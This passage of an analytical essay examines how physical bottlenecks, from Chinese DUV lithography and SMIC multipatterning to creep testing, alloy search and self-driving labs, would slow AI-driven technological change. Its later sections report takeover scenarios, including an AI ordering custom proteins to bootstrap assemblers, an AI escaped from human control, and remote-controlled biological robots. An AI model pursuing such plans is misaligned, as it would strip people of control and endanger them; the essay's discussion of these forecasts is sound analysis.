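Even these machines may depend on foreign optics. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese DUV prototype uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses presumably came from ASML machines. Aishengna has absorbed the team that developed this prototype. If its production machines use the same lenses, the number it can build will be limited by how many lenses it can find.

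China also lacked organisation. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst quoted by Stanciuc, describes Huawei as the project manager for the DUV effort, which needs thousands of suppliers and customers to coordinate. China had some of those suppliers for years, but a chip factory loses money whenever it tries an unproven machine, and nobody had enough influence to make factories take that loss. As with jet engines, some of China's delay therefore came from how it organised the work, and a better design would not have removed it.

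### Printing the same layer several times

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes up for its lack of EUV by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* cites a microscope study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found wires at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres in a Huawei phone chip. The finest pitch a DUV machine can print in a single exposure is 71 nanometres, 2.2 times as large, so two exposures would not be enough. SMIC apparently uses at least four on some layers.

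The chip is surprisingly dense. Xataka's *SMIC ya tiene lista la tecnología de fabricación de chips más avanzada* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV. But N6 dates from about 2020, and Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, finds that SMIC's process is slower and less efficient than newer ones.

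Repeated exposure costs machine time. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says the industry's rule was that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV was cheaper from four. The exposures also have to line up with one another. If neighbouring lines come from separate exposures, each typically misplaced by 2 nanometres, the gap between them varies by

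√2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 nanometres,

out of a gap of only about 16. Designers can allow for this by spacing some features further apart, which makes the chip larger.

A larger chip also has a lower *yield*, the share of chips that work. If faults fall at random on a wafer, with D of them per square centimetre, the yield of a chip with area A is about e^(−AD). Suppose that an EUV process makes chips of 1 square centimetre with 0.3 faults on each square centimetre, and that repeated exposure raises the area to 1.2 and the faults to 0.5. Ignoring the wafer's edge, one wafer of 707 square centimetres gives

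with EUV: 707 × e^(−0.3) ≈ 524 good chips

with repeated exposure: (707 ÷ 1.2) × e^(−0.6) ≈ 323 good chips.

Modest losses in size and quality would together reduce output by almost 40%. SMIC does not publish its yields, so its real loss could be smaller or larger. As a rough comparison from memory chips, Morgan Stanley, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT gets a third as many bits from a wafer as its Western competitors, and attributes about a third of the shortfall to CXMT's older process.

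Skill can partly make up for the lack of EUV. The American memory maker Micron kept up with rivals that used EUV by controlling its DUV process tightly and designing its chips to suit it. But memory is easier to make because it repeats the same structure millions of times. Micron eventually adopted EUV too, and Mack doubts that anyone could make the newest generations of processors economically without it.

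China's workaround now limits how many chips it can make more than what it can design. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Yu also says that advanced capacity falls short of demand. Huawei is trying a further workaround, stacking layers of circuits so that signals travel a shorter distance. This can improve a phone chip without finer printing, but each chip still uses scarce capacity at SMIC.

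### An engineer's estimate of what AI could add

An engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung chip factory in the United States has estimated how much faster chip production would grow if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed. He expects growth in advanced chips to rise from 14% a year to between 16.8 and 18.2% over the next two or three years, and growth in all chips from 7% to between 8.4 and 9.1%. That is a 20 to 30% increase in the growth rate, which makes a much smaller difference to the number of chips. After three years, the output of advanced chips would be higher than otherwise by a factor of between

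1.168³ ÷ 1.14³ ≈ 1.08 and 1.182³ ÷ 1.14³ ≈ 1.11.

He gives three main reasons. First, ASML's customers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine, and its suppliers cannot quickly make more optics and other parts. Second, a new factory takes years to build, and he thinks better planning would save only three to six months. Third, engineers cannot predict yield well enough from simulations, because a change at one step can cause faults hundreds of steps later. They have to process real wafers, which can take months, then adjust the settings and try again. He thinks humanoid robots would add little because machines already do almost everything in these factories except repairs.

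After more than three years of working in chip factories, the engineer is 70 to 80% confident about these bottlenecks, but he is much less confident about what AI will be able to do. He calls the growth figure a guess because companies keep much of the relevant data secret. He relied heavily on an AI model for research and writing. Although he checked the result, it gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a year in some places and 65 a quarter in others. ASML's annual results show sales of 53 in 2023 and 44 in 2024, so the yearly figure is much closer.

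He would change his mind if AI could predict yields accurately without test wafers, or if ASML increased its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Concrete that reached full strength in hours would also persuade him, as would a new, quickly scalable way to print chips without EUV, or past cases of automation removing the need for repeated physical trials in a complex industry.

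ASML's sales figures weaken his argument about machine supply. Sales fell from 53 machines to 44, so the company was probably not making as many as it physically could, although the date it records each sale can move a few sales from one year to another. Customers' orders must also have limited sales, and those orders depend on how many chips the customers expect to sell. If AI greatly increased the demand for chips, ASML and its suppliers would have more reason to expand.

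Existing factories could also produce more. The engineer uses a yield of 70% as an example. If AI helped a factory raise that to 80%, it would get 14% more good chips from the same machines. That gain alone is larger than his estimate for three years of faster growth. Factories that have made a chip for a long time often have higher yields and less to gain. But he names yield as one of the things AI could improve most, and he never shows how he combined the possible improvements into 20 or 30%.

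China's experience supports his claim that the parts are hard to make. Thousands of engineers there, with generous funding and guidance from former ASML staff, still do not have good enough mirrors. An AI working with ASML and Zeiss would start from a much better position because it could use their records and existing polishing machines, and it would be helping them make more of something they already know how to make.

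His conclusion is more convincing for two or three years than for ten. Chipmakers have already installed or ordered most of the EUV machines they will use in two years. Over ten years, Zeiss could train more people and set up more polishing lines, even if each mirror still took months to finish.

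## Which delays thinking can shorten and which take fixed time

Someone who thought a thousand times faster than Zeiss's engineers could plan the polishing of an EUV mirror sooner, but the polishing would still take months. Other delays in building a tool chain come from working out what to do next, and a better designer could shorten those greatly.

Developing a new turbine blade involves both kinds of delay. Engineers have to design the blade, search among thousands of possible alloys, and make samples and test them in a furnace, and foundry workers have to learn to cast it. Faster thinking directly speeds up the design and the search. Making and testing the samples involve *fixed physical time*, the time a process or test takes however well somebody plans it. Better thinking can shorten the workers' training only partly, because good advice saves a trainee some mistakes but does not replace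 practice.

### How much faster the whole project goes

Let f be the share of a project's time that is fixed, and suppose that everything else goes s times as fast. Work that used to take one year now takes f + (1 − f)/s years, so

overall gain = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s).

If three years of a ten-year project are fixed and the work in the other seven goes ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 years, about 2.7 times as fast overall. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take three years.

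| Fixed share f | Gain if the rest goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, speeding it up further helps little unless f, the share of the original time that faster thinking can't shorten, is small. Reducing f from 0.3 to 0.1 helps much more.

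The formula is often too pessimistic because it assumes that faster thinking leaves the physical work unchanged. Suppose the three fixed years consist of six half-year rounds of tests. A designer who predicts the results well enough to need only two rounds cuts the fixed time to one year. Running several tests at the same time or finding a quicker test also reduces it.

### Making a long test shorter

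Creep tests show how far a quicker test can go. Creep speeds up with temperature, so engineers test a metal hotter than it will run in service and calculate how long it would have lasted. They often use the Larson-Miller rule. For a given stress, if T is the temperature in kelvins and t is the time in hours until the metal breaks, then

T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

stays the same when the temperature changes. The 20 is a typical value, which engineers adjust for each metal. A 1,000-hour test at 1,100 K gives 1,100 × 23 = 25,300. At 1,150 K, the bracket has to equal 25,300 ÷ 1,150 = 22, so log₁₀ t is 2 and the test takes 100 hours. By the same rule, 100,000 hours at 1,100 K, more than eleven years, corresponds to only 100 hours at 1,250 K.

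The rule works only if the metal fails in the same way in both tests. *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (Sawada, 2026) describes how engineers had overestimated the 100,000-hour strength of three power-station steels, Grades 91, 92 and 122. In Grade 91, the steel's fine internal structure softens evenly under the high stress of a short test, but under the lower stress of real service it softens first beside the boundaries between grains. Over many years a new compound also forms and uses up the tiny particles that strengthen the steel.

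In June 2004 a pipe in a Japanese power station leaked steam because its steel had lower creep strength than the designers had estimated. Kimura (2024), in *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel*, explains that engineers trust creep data only for periods up to about three times as long as the test. A nuclear reactor with a 60-year design life needs strength figures for 500,000 hours, so some tests must run for nearly 20 years.

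Better analysis can replace some test time. Kimura proposed analysing the high-stress and low-stress results separately, so that the many short tests do not hide the early weakening in the long ones. Engineers corrected the permitted stresses this way after the leak, though they still needed some long tests at low stress.

Some changes in materials are so slow that hardly anyone would think to test for them. Sawada reports that graphite, which can start a fracture, formed in one carbon steel after 232,983.5 hours (nearly 27 years) at 400°C. Japanese standards warned of graphite only above 425°C.

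These failures show the limits of the formulas engineers used. A designer with a much better theory of steel might have predicted both the softening and the graphite, but a regulator would want evidence that the theory was right before letting people live near the reactor. Test time also depends on how long the machine must last. An engine replaced after 25 hours, like the Jumo 004, can be tested for its full service life in about a day.

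### Searching for alloys by computer

Computers have greatly shortened the search for promising alloys. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoMAT, a system in which a language model suggests a known alloy and simulation software looks for better compositions near it. One of its titanium alloys was 13% stronger and 8.1% less dense than the aerospace alloy it started from. The software had predicted a strength of 772 megapascals, below the target of about 850, but the real sample reached 940. The researchers had to cast and pull the metal to learn that it met the target.

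Yang and colleagues say that AutoMAT cuts alloy discovery from years to weeks. They estimate that screening 43,000 compositions by hand, at 100 a day, would take about two years, whereas AutoMAT took less than a week. But AutoMAT apparently saved much of that time by narrowing the list to 3,161 compositions before evaluating them in detail. At 100 a day, a person with the same short list would have needed only about 32 working days.

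Casting and testing took several more weeks. If they took six, the gain over two years of screening is

(104 + 6) ÷ (1 + 6) ≈ 16 times,

but the gain over 32 working days, or 6.4 weeks, is

(6.4 + 6) ÷ (1 + 6) ≈ 1.8 times.

The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well people would have chosen without the system.

Two other groups studied alloys of metals with very high melting points, a class that American engineers had once tried and failed to turn into turbine blades. Giles, Shortt and colleagues (2025), in *High-Throughput Exploration of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys for Strength and Plasticity*, used computer models to predict the properties of more than 100,000 of these alloys. They then made some of those predicted to perform best, and several had a better combination of strength and plasticity (the ability to deform without breaking) than any earlier alloy of this kind.

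Many refractory alloys burn away in hot air. In *Active Learning Discovery of High Temperature Oxidation Resistant Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys*, Bejjipurapu, Karumuri and colleagues (2025) looked for ones that do not. They used a statistical model, fitted to data on 81 known alloys, to pick five more to make. They heated these for 24 hours at 1,000°C, added the results to the data and repeated the process. The first five absorbed a lot of oxygen, with some gaining over 90 milligrams per square centimetre. By the sixth round, the researchers had found two alloys that gained less than 1 milligram per square centimetre. If they heated each batch of five together, the whole search needed only six days of furnace time. Making the samples was less predictable, and when a composition came out wrong, the model sometimes selected the same recipe again.

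A turbine part has to last much longer than 24 hours. On the two best alloys, the oxide formed a film that slowed further oxidation, so that the weight gained grew roughly with the square root of time. If that continued, an alloy that gained 0.6 milligrams in 24 hours would after 10,000 hours have gained

0.6 × √(10,000 ÷ 24) ≈ 12 milligrams per square centimetre.

The film might also crack or flake off long before then, which a one-day test could easily miss.

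### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how many experiments such systems save. The median reduction was sixfold, with a range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Most studies compared the software with choosing experiments at random, although competent chemists don't choose that way, and many replayed old data instead of running new experiments. In one simulated search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten.

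Software does better in more complicated searches. In another comparison, 50 expert chemists tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable conditions. The chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best combination, which none of the chemists found. Almost all of these systems used general statistical methods with little chemistry built in, so an AI that also used knowledge of the reaction might need fewer trials. But Adesiji and colleagues counted experiments rather than time, and a sixfold saving does not make a project six times as fast if most of the time goes on building the laboratory or checking the results.

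Robots can also run many trials at once. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. This saves a lot of time when the tests do not depend on one another. But if the choice of each test depends on the last result, extra equipment cannot remove the wait between rounds.

When robots make samples quickly, checking them can become the slow part. A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran for 17 days in an experiment published in 2023. Chemistry World reports that it attempted 58 compounds and that its developers claimed 41 successes, all of them new materials. An outside critique concluded that none was new. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in *Author Correction*, which Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, dates to January 2026. They said they had meant new to the software,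 "not necessarily new to science". They also re-examined the X-ray measurements by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, leaving four uncertain. A-Lab therefore made most of what it attempted, but people took far longer than 17 days to establish what it had made.

Discovery is also a small part of the time it takes to bring a material into use. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) puts the usual time from laboratory to commercial product at 10 to 20 years. If discovery took two years and the rest took 15, making discovery instantaneous would shorten the total from 17 years to 15. Some of those 15 years go to testing and building factories, but others go to finding customers and funding, tasks that have no physically fixed duration.

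### Learning by hand

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners learn laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, and the other half had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The main measure was whether participants could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus.

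Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. In growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, though this difference could also be chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the data fit anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

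The participants' records suggest that the models helped so little because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. The models did help people get started, since those who had them got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument and what healthy cells look like.

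The trial is weak evidence that language models make no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success on the main measure, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial also doesn't show what later models could do, or how much they would help experienced technicians, who can recognise bad advice. It does give some evidence against the view that laboratory skill has to pass from teacher to pupil, since more than half of the beginners learned to grow cells using only the internet, far more than the researchers had expected.

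Robots could shorten this part of the delay more than better advice does. Each new furnace worker in France had to learn to make crucible steel through practice, but once one robot can do it, a factory can copy its program to a thousand others. The first robot would still need time to practice on real furnaces.

### When the slow stage is other people

Even in software, which needs no furnaces or creep tests, faster work at one stage speeds up the whole much less than expected. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the most advanced set of tools, developers recorded 180% more changes to code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions.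 In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not.

If the number of changes is a rough measure of coding speed, the formula for the overall gain gives the share of work that AI had not sped up:

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/2.8) = 1.3, so f ≈ 0.64.

On that estimate, even instant coding would multiply releases by only 1/0.64, an increase of about 56%. In a more detailed model by Demirer and colleagues, unlimited automation of the early stages also yields only a finite gain, because people still have to review the code. But counting releases may understate the benefit, since a developer can put more improvements into each one.

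This limit is already shifting as tools improve. Tools that only completed a programmer's lines raised releases by 10%, while the full set raised them by three times as much. Later AI systems could write code that needs less checking, or review it themselves, but we can't tell from the study how far releases would then rise. Faster design could create similar queues for a factory's furnaces and test rigs, which a manager could clear by buying more equipment. But that would not shorten a single 20-year creep test or the months a wafer spends in a chip factory.

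## Whether superintelligent AI could skip the tool chain

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that thinks far better and faster than the best human experts in every field. Some people expect such a system to transform physical technology soon after it arrives. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, as expecting "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" after a year or two of work by a vast population of superhuman AIs.

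People who expect a slower change can argue from the history of tools and materials:

1. Major inventions have had to wait for tools and materials.
2. More intelligence would not have removed those waits.
3. The technologies that could transform the world, or decide a war, need tools that do not exist yet.
4. Building those tools takes physical steps that have to happen one after another.

If this is true, even a superintelligence would need years or decades. But the argument fails if existing tools could make even one decisive technology, however long Watt or Whittle had to wait. Whether it takes years or decades also matters, because a government with five years to respond is in a much worse position than one with fifty.

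### What more intelligence would have changed

Some major inventions, such as the electronic computer, could not be built until the right tools or materials existed, but others, such as the flying shuttle, could have been built earlier if someone had thought of them. The argument that the tool chain would delay a superintelligent AI therefore needs the stronger claim that cleverer people could not have shortened the delays.

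*Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on Kevin Kelly's blog *The Technium*, argues that people who expect sudden change confuse intelligence with work. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking cleverly enough can solve any problem. He argues that no AI could work out how the human body functions by reading everything published so far, because scientists have not yet collected the necessary data. Likewise, he says, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a huge machine that smashes particles together.

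*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives examples of inventions that people could have made long before they did. It claims that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, which first flew in 1783. A rough calculation supports this. On a mild day, a cubic metre of air heated to 100°C can lift about 0.28 kilograms. If a round balloon is D metres across and its cloth weighs 0.25 kilograms per square metre, then

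load it can carry ≈ 0.28 × πD³/6 − 0.25 × πD² kilograms.

A balloon 12 metres across could carry about 140 kilograms, enough for a passenger, a basket and a small fire. It would need about 450 square metres of linen. Ancient sailmakers could have woven that much, but they would also have had to seal the cloth. In 1975 two enthusiasts flew briefly over Peru in a balloon of cotton and reeds, modelled on what the ancient Nazca people could have built.

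The reply's other examples are weaker. One is the long delay between the first lenses and the first microscopes, but an ancient lens of cloudy glass or roughly polished crystal would have made a poor microscope.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a modern example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that such discoveries would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He also notes that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. But successful scientists attract money and good colleagues, which could explain some of their later discoveries. Biologists also spent part of the 25 years on experiments to find out what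 CRISPR does in bacteria, so a brilliant biologist in 1987 could not have eliminated the delay entirely.

Kelly is therefore wrong if he means that more intelligence rarely shortens a wait. His collider example holds up better than his general rule, because older equipment could not have reached the same energies, however it was rearranged. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of the post, he adds that imaginative or persistent people often succeed where the smartest fail. That is reasonable for human scientists, but an AI could be persistent too.

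### Cells as factories that already exist

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, say the decisive tools already exist. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. Like all cells, algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. On this view, a superintelligence would only have to adapt a factory already found in nature.

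Such factories would multiply very quickly. A cell that weighs a trillionth of a gram and doubles every day would, with enough light and nutrients, become

2⁵⁰ × 10⁻¹² grams ≈ 1.1 kilograms

after 50 days. The time it took to design the first one would therefore matter much more than the time it took to make more.

The engineer Eric Drexler had made a similar argument from cells in the 1980s. He proposed *assemblers*, molecular machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He later analysed designs made of stiff, diamond-like materials. A working assembler would make most of the machine tools developed over time unnecessary. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, so two parts with the same atoms in the same places would match without gauges or filing.

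Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that there would not be room for them. The atoms would also stick to the fingers and could not be released. Drexler answered that neither ribosomes nor his designs used such fingers. When the two debated in print in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and so could not make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his machines would work without a liquid, by moving reactive molecules mechanically.

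The ribosome is a good answer to anyone who says that no molecular machine can build other molecular machines. But it joins together only some twenty kinds of building block, into chains that fold up into soft proteins. It does not show that a machine could place atoms one by one in a diamond. Heat makes that difficult, because it shakes everything at this scale. If an arm has stiffness s and temperature T, and k is Boltzmann's constant, its tip wanders from its intended position by a typical distance of

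√(kT ÷ s).

At room temperature, thermal motion shifts an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring atoms in a diamond. An arm a hundred times softer moves by about 0.2 nanometres and would often put an atom in the wrong place. An AI that started with soft biological parts might therefore have to use them to make stiffer ones first.

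*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical post, quotes a version of Yudkowsky's older account of how this could happen. An AI orders custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories and combines them into a crude assembler. The assembler makes a second generation of tools, which make a third, and so on until the AI can build with diamond-like materials. This is still a tool chain, and it would be fast only if each stage were quick and the AI's designs worked after very few attempts.

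*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* doubts that they would. Engineers still describe many complicated systems with formulas fitted to experiments, because they cannot calculate the behaviour from basic physics. Even when physicists claim to have made such a calculation, they often leave out details that only an experiment can justify ignoring. The post accepts that living cells copy themselves well, but says that directing large numbers of tiny machines to do something useful remains hard.

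One step in these scenarios has since largely come true. Kelly's post mocked the idea that an AI would work out how proteins fold within a few hours. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of many natural proteins, a success that Amodei contrasts with decades of careful physics modelling. AlphaFold saved biologists a great many experiments, but only because it could learn from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly half a century. Predicting a protein's shape is also much easier than designing a new machine out of proteins.

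The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, was highly uncertain whether anyone could make tiny self-replicating machines that might consume the earth's resources. Cells are strong evidence that molecular factories can copy themselves quickly, but much weaker evidence that a designer could soon turn cells into factories for computers or aircraft.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that this uncertainty matters less than it seems. Animals turn air and simple feed into complicated bodies, and some small ones can double their numbers in one to three days, so an AI might grow remote-controlled biological robots instead of building with diamond. If it had only robot factories, it would also need mines and ships, and people might then get two or three chances to make AI safe instead of one.

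### Tests that have to wait for other tests

Amodei takes a middle position. He lists several limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold AI back heavily at first, but thinks it would find ways around many of them over time, for example by inventing a test that lets biologists learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals.

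His forecast for biology is 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, but open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. These guesses can be consistent. Suppose each discovery needs five successive year-long rounds of experiments, and most discoveries do not depend on one another. With enough laboratories, a thousand discoveries could all be completed in the fifth year, but none in the first.

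The number of rounds is not always fixed, because a laboratory can sometimes replace rounds with extra tests. Suppose that a designer is looking for the right furnace temperature among M possible settings, and that each test shows only whether a setting is too hot or too cold. If the laboratory runs k tests at a time, then

rounds needed ≈ log M ÷ log(k + 1).

Searching a million settings takes 20 rounds with one test per round, or 3 rounds with 99 tests per round. If a round lasts six months, running tests in parallel shortens the search from ten years to eighteen months, though it uses 297 tests instead of 20. This approach fails when one round has to build the equipment for the next. Each step in a tool chain depends on the previous one in this way, so extra laboratories help within each step much more than between steps.

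*Think Twice* suggests that a superintelligence might also learn from ten well-chosen experiments what people would need a thousand to discover, though these figures are only illustrative. As historical evidence, it cites the Second World War, estimating that innovation then ran three or four times as fast as before because governments provided more money and researchers worked harder. It acknowledges that this estimate is subjective. It also counts jet aircraft among the war's inventions, although Whittle's engine first ran in 1937, before the war. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise says that a superintelligence would have to run physical tests, but predicts that the delay would hinder it little.

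The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer delay. In a 2025 guide to their views, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so a system that improves its own design cannot remove them. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* describes such limits at every stage, from turning an AI model into a product to reorganising the businesses that use it. He expects AI's effects to unfold over decades and compares them with the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

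Part of this delay comes from testing in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarizes Narayanan's view that developers have to wait for a self-driving car to encounter failures it can learn from, and that people may not want it to learn on them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that AI can progress only as fast as this real-world testing allows. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) also expects slower progress than Amodei does, because it gives more weight to laws, institutions and human imperfections as obstacles.

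These arguments explain well why a hospital or an airline might take decades to change. They apply less well to a government racing to build a weapon, which can waive its own rules and does not need customers, and least to an AI that has escaped human control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be)" outside it, and describe their view as partly a prescription. Some of the delay they expect therefore depends on people choosing to keep those limits.

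Several readers criticised Amodei from the opposite side, complaining that he imagines AIs slightly smarter than the best scientists for five or ten years without explaining why progress would stop there. They also thought that robots could run experiments at least ten times as fast as people. Amodei had addressed part of this in a footnote, saying that AI would probably keep improving itself, but with diminishing returns as other limits took over. One reader replied that nobody can be confident there is no way around each of these limits. That is true, but it doesn't justify confidence that there is one.

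### From directed workers to robot factories

If molecular machines proved slow to develop, an AI could still build tools with larger machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, sketches how fast industry might grow once AI can do all the thinking. The research organisation Forethought published it as a rough note and warns that it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

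In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. It could watch them through phone cameras, advise each one and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also double the number of people doing manual work. Together,

2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

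which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output. They give no date for reaching it, but think the change could in principle happen quite quickly because it needs no new kind of machine.

The tenfold figure is probably too high for industries that already use their machines fully. Giving a foundry's workers better advice would not let them pour ten times as many turbine blades from the same furnaces. Chip factories are an even clearer case. The Samsung engineer estimated that AI doing all the office work would raise chip growth by only 20 to 30%.

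In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories that make their parts. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the number of robots would take to double. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment, which suggests two years, or less with better management. They also estimate that a humanoid robot that matched a very good labourer and worked day and night would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this second estimate to between one and two years because building new factories so quickly would cost far more, then shorten it because AI would replace expensive human planners. They settle on about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

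They then assume that robots get cheaper with experience, as solar panels and many other products have. From similar industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. They also calculate that the earth receives enough sunlight to run about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as manufacturers have ever made. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings. If the growth rate rises in steps, reaching that number takes:

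| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | If the first doubling takes 1 year | If the first doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Growth rate never rises | 30 years | 60 years |

The answer depends largely on how quickly experience makes robots cheaper, and nobody has reliable figures for that. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that robots need other machines, factories and infrastructure. If one of these improves more slowly and has no substitute, it limits how fast everything else can grow. For example, today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an industry powered only by such panels could not keep doubling faster than about once a year. But Epoch AI cites a study by Damon Binder of a very simple solar power system, designed for an economy with abundant robot labour,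 that could double in a matter of weeks.

The third stage is nanotechnology, since smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar put the lower limit on doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

Some readers thought the whole forecast too slow. They argued that a superintelligence should be able to beat a fruit fly's doubling time, since evolution did not select for the fastest doubling possible. It might also learn more from each robot it built than human engineers do, or skip large robots and start with biology or nanotechnology. But a fruit fly grows a small body from food that other organisms have made, and it does not have to mine copper or manufacture chips. An industry that had to produce all its own ingredients might take much longer to copy itself.

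### Estimating the time for one technology at a time

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, thinks these disputes have focused too much on how capable AI will become and too little on how hard particular technologies are to build. In July 2026 it proposed a method for studying the second question. A researcher would precisely define a technology, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward. The researcher would then state assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Finally, the researcher would estimate how long the AI workers would take to build the technology, or what resources they would need.

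Applying this to the argument for delay would mean listing the tools a technology requires, the rounds of testing each tool needs and the time each round takes. Other researchers could then dispute a particular entry instead of arguing about superintelligence in general. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's solar study. Engineers have often mapped routes to future technologies, but without saying what AI would contribute.

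Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody can model a mind far better than their own by suggesting that a researcher start with a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If those could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. But if they would need fifty years, that wouldn't show that a superintelligence would need as long, because it might find a shorter route. The study would still show which steps it had to shorten.

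Epoch AI offers two successes to answer the charge that such forecasts are useless. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u and the rocket has to gain speed v, then, ignoring gravity and air resistance during the climb,

mass at launch ÷ mass after burning the fuel = e^(v/u).

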